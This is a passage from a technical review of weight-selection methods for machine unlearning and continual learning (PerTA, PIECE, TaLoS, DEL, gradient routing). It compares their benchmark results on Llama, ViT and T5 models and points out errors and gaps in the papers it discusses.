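DEL came closest to the retrained network on forgetting, but on ImageNet-100 it lost almost five times as much test accuracy as training all the weights with a penalty did. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues say that methods that change the whole network tend to make it forget too much. But most of their figures for those methods, by their definition of the difference, indicate that the network forgot too little.

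They also ran the shuffling test on the selected channels. With 16% of the weights selected, accuracy on the forgotten images was 2.9 points too high with DEL's channels and 8.6 points too high with random ones. For CritMem, the figures were 13.3 and 18.6. Choosing particular channels therefore helped both methods by 5 to 6 points, whereas in the language models, random regions did as well as located ones. But DEL beat CritMem by about 10 points even when both used random channels, so most of its advantage must come from how many channels it takes from each layer.

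DEL also may not depend much on memorisation of particular images. When the forget set was a random sample of CIFAR-10, channels chosen using scores from the whole training set worked nearly as well as those chosen using scores from the forget set.

### Rescaling the update to each weight

Task arithmetic, which subtracts the changes made by fine-tuning on the forget set, can remove much more than intended. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* examined the 30 weights with the largest values in the subtracted update. For most of them, the update pointed in a direction that raises the loss on the retain set.

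The paper's method, PerTA, multiplies each weight's movement by

w = |g_f|^τ / (|g_f|^τ + |g_r|^τ)

where g_f and g_r are the weight's gradients on the forget and retain sets. (The published formula adds a small constant to prevent division by zero.) A weight with gradients of 3 and 1 makes 75% of the full movement if τ is 1, and 90% if τ is 2. The paper calls the second version an approximation of Fisher information. As written, however, it squares the average gradient instead of averaging the squared gradients, which is the shortcut that van de Ven criticised.

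The results below are for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, averaged over forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can complete by itself. The best forgetting score is zero.

| Model | Forgetting score | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −11.81 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
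| Trained only on the retain set | 0 | 0.064 | 0.748 |
| Plain task arithmetic | −6.17 | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| PerTA, τ = 1 | −0.69 | 0.072 | 0.376 |
| PerTA, τ = 2 | −0.87 | 0.080 | 0.414 |

PerTA roughly doubled what the model retained compared with plain task arithmetic, and gave up little of the forgetting. In the 3-billion-weight version, extraction strength on the retain set was 0.304 with plain task arithmetic and 0.613 with PerTA at τ = 2. PerTA's score was still well below the 0.887 of the model trained without the forget set.

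Part of the improvement probably comes from changing the weights less overall. Multiplying every weight's movement by the same well-chosen constant also worked reasonably well, but the results were highly sensitive to the constant. PerTA doesn't require searching for a constant, and gradients from only a fifth of the data worked about as well as gradients from all of it. PerTA is therefore a practical improvement on plain task arithmetic, but it still fails the second test.

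### Updating one weight in a thousand

PIECE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, is for adding knowledge. Before each new task, it scores every weight on the new data, then trains the top 0.1% and freezes the rest. One version, PIECE-F, uses the empirical Fisher. The other, PIECE-S, uses

score = |average of g| / √(average of g² + a small constant)

PIECE-S favours weights whose gradients agree from one example to the next. A weight with gradients of 0.5 and 0.5 on two examples scores close to 1, while a weight with gradients of +1 and −1 scores 0. VILA would rank these two weights the other way round, because it subtracts the square of the average gradient from the average squared gradient. PIECE-S gives high scores to weights that can usefully move in one direction. This makes sense for learning, but it doesn't show that the weights already store anything.

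Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight tasks in sequence, including finance, science and mathematics. They used HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to test an ability the model already had.

| Method | Average on the eight tasks at the end | Average change on earlier tasks | HumanEval (34.2% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 39.2 | −10.7 | 0% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 33.0 | −10.1 | 0% |
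| Low-rank adapters | 46.0 | −4.4 | 28.1% |
| PIECE-F | 50.1 | −2.7 | 29.9% |
| PIECE-S | 49.1 | −1.8 | 32.3% |

PIECE learned the new tasks better than the alternatives in this table and did less damage. When Wang and colleagues increased the share of trainable weights, forgetting became much worse, and the model learned less with 5% of its weights trainable than with 1%. This fits the role of k in the limit on interference.

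Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues compare PIECE with ten other methods, but none of them trains a random 0.1% of the weights, so the benefit could come partly from training so few weights. Zhang and colleagues did find that training high-Fisher weights worked better for mathematics than training random ones. The results for Qwen3-14B also seem to contain an error. Wang and colleagues report an average of 49.8 for PIECE-F over the eight tasks, but the eight scores in the same table average 43.6, barely ahead of the best adapter method at 43.2.

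Wang and colleagues also checked whether forgetting was worse when two tasks selected more of the same weights. The correlation was close to zero for both versions of PIECE. Most tasks shared few selected weights, so any effect of overlap would have been hard to detect. But we'd also expect this result if tasks interfere through interactions between different weights, in which case keeping their selected weights separate isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

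### Training the weights that matter least

TaLoS, a method by Iurada and colleagues, makes the opposite choice from PIECE. It calculates Fisher information with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, then trains only the weights with the *lowest* scores, which made up 1% to 10% of the model in their experiments. This is meant to make η as small as possible, so that an edit for one task hardly affects the others.

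Editing the weights that are least important for one task is safe only if they are also unimportant for tasks the researcher hasn't tested. Iurada and colleagues zeroed the 10% of weights with the lowest scores on one dataset and measured accuracy on the others. For every pair of datasets, accuracy stayed between 94% and 105% of its original level in ViT-L/14, a large image model, and between 98% and 102% in T5-Large, an older language model. The lowest-ranked weights may therefore be more consistent across tasks than the highest-ranked ones.

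The table shows average accuracy after two kinds of edit. The first adds the changes from all the tasks (eight for ViT-B/32, seven for T5-Large) to one model. The second subtracts the changes for one task to remove that task as fully as possible while keeping at least 95% of the accuracy on a control task.

| Weights trained | ViT-B/32: all tasks added | ViT-B/32: one task removed | T5-Large: all tasks added | T5-Large: one task removed |
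|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.7% | 47.7% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| All | 71.3% | 24.0% | 75.4% | 41.5% |
| Top-ranked (LoTA) | 64.9% | 21.1% | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Least sensitive (TaLoS) | 79.7% | 11.0% | 79.1% | 37.2% |

TaLoS gave the best result in every column, but removal was much less effective in the language model. Because the experiment limits damage to the control task in advance, the second test is partly built into these figures.

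LoTA did particularly badly on ViT-B/32, where training on pictures of cars reduced accuracy on the other seven datasets to between 6% and 35% of its original level. TaLoS kept it at 96% or more. But LoTA did better than full fine-tuning on ViT-B/16, a related model, so choosing top-ranked weights doesn't always cause this much damage. In the first block of ViT-B/32, LoTA selected 80% of the weights that rescale the token vectors before the MLP. Changing those weights would affect how the model processes almost any input, which might explain the drop in accuracy.

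PIECE and TaLoS can both work because interference depends on how many weights change and by how much, as well as on how sensitive those weights are. PIECE changes very few weights, while TaLoS changes more weights that each matter less. The two methods may also be less opposed than they appear, because PIECE-S divides by the typical size of the gradient and so can give a high score to a weight whose gradients are small but consistent. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same model.

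For unlearning, too, it is unclear which end of the ranking to edit. The abstract of *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong, 2025) recommends updating the weights with the largest curvature. But the paper's explanation of the method describes looking for weights along which the loss is widely flat, which would mean small curvature.

TaLoS may also be a poor choice when forgetting has to last. It leaves the weights most important for a skill untouched and reduces the skill's effect by changing other weights. As in the example with two neurons, the original knowledge could still be there, and further training could uncover it. A relearning test, which retrains the model on what it has forgotten, would settle this, but the main experiments for TaLoS, PerTA and DEL didn't include one.

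### Protecting important weights instead of deleting them

Mistakes in a ranking usually do less harm when researchers use it to protect weights than when they use it to delete them. Deleting a weight that other skills need immediately makes the model worse at those skills, but if researchers wrongly freeze a weight, the model can often learn the new task by changing others. Mistakes do even less harm with Elastic Weight Consolidation, which makes important weights harder to change but doesn't freeze them.

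Protecting weights also has limits. Llama 3 8B's HumanEval score fell from 34.2% to zero with Elastic Weight Consolidation, just as it did with no protection. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of access to earlier training data. Importance scores calculated only on the eight new tasks don't show which weights programming depends on.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Elastic Weight Consolidation barely protected the new tasks either. In Llama 3 8B, earlier tasks lost 10.1 points with it, compared with 10.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. It helped more in Qwen3-14B, where it reduced the drop from 16.2 points to 8.3. The penalty may have been too weak for Llama 3 8B, or the importance scores may have been close to zero for tasks on which the model was confident.

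The zero on HumanEval also doesn't prove that the model could no longer program. After the same training, it scored 50.1 on Py150, a test of code questions that was the last task in the sequence. It may have learned to give answers in a form that HumanEval marks wrong. That would still fail the second test, since a user who asked for a program wouldn't get a working one, but it might be easier to repair than a lost skill.

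### Choosing the location during training

If developers know in advance what they may want to remove, they can try to control where the model learns it. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), developers label some of the training data and assign it to a region of the network. During the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, a mask multiplies the gradients for each labelled example, usually by 1 inside the region and by 0 outside it.

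We can write this for a single activation *a* with mask value m:

a → m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

The function stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but doesn't let any gradient through. The two parts add up to *a*, so the model's output stays the same, but the gradient is multiplied by *m*. If *m* is 0, the example can't change the weights that feed this activation by way of this path. Earlier layers may need masks too, because gradients can still reach them through the neurons inside the region.

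Any gradient-based optimiser can train with these masks, and *Gradient Routing* describes the code as straightforward and efficient. The main burden comes before training, when developers have to label the data, choose the region and decide what they might want to remove.

*Beyond Data Filtering* reported slow relearning after using selective gradient masking, a later version of this idea. This is the best evidence that the result lasts, and it is the kind the third test requires, but it concerns knowledge that developers can pick out by topic.

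A general skill such as arithmetic would be harder to confine. It appears in recipes, invoices and news reports as well as textbooks, and the rest of the network can learn it from any example without a label. The forward pass also uses the whole network throughout training, so other skills may come to depend on the region that developers plan to delete.
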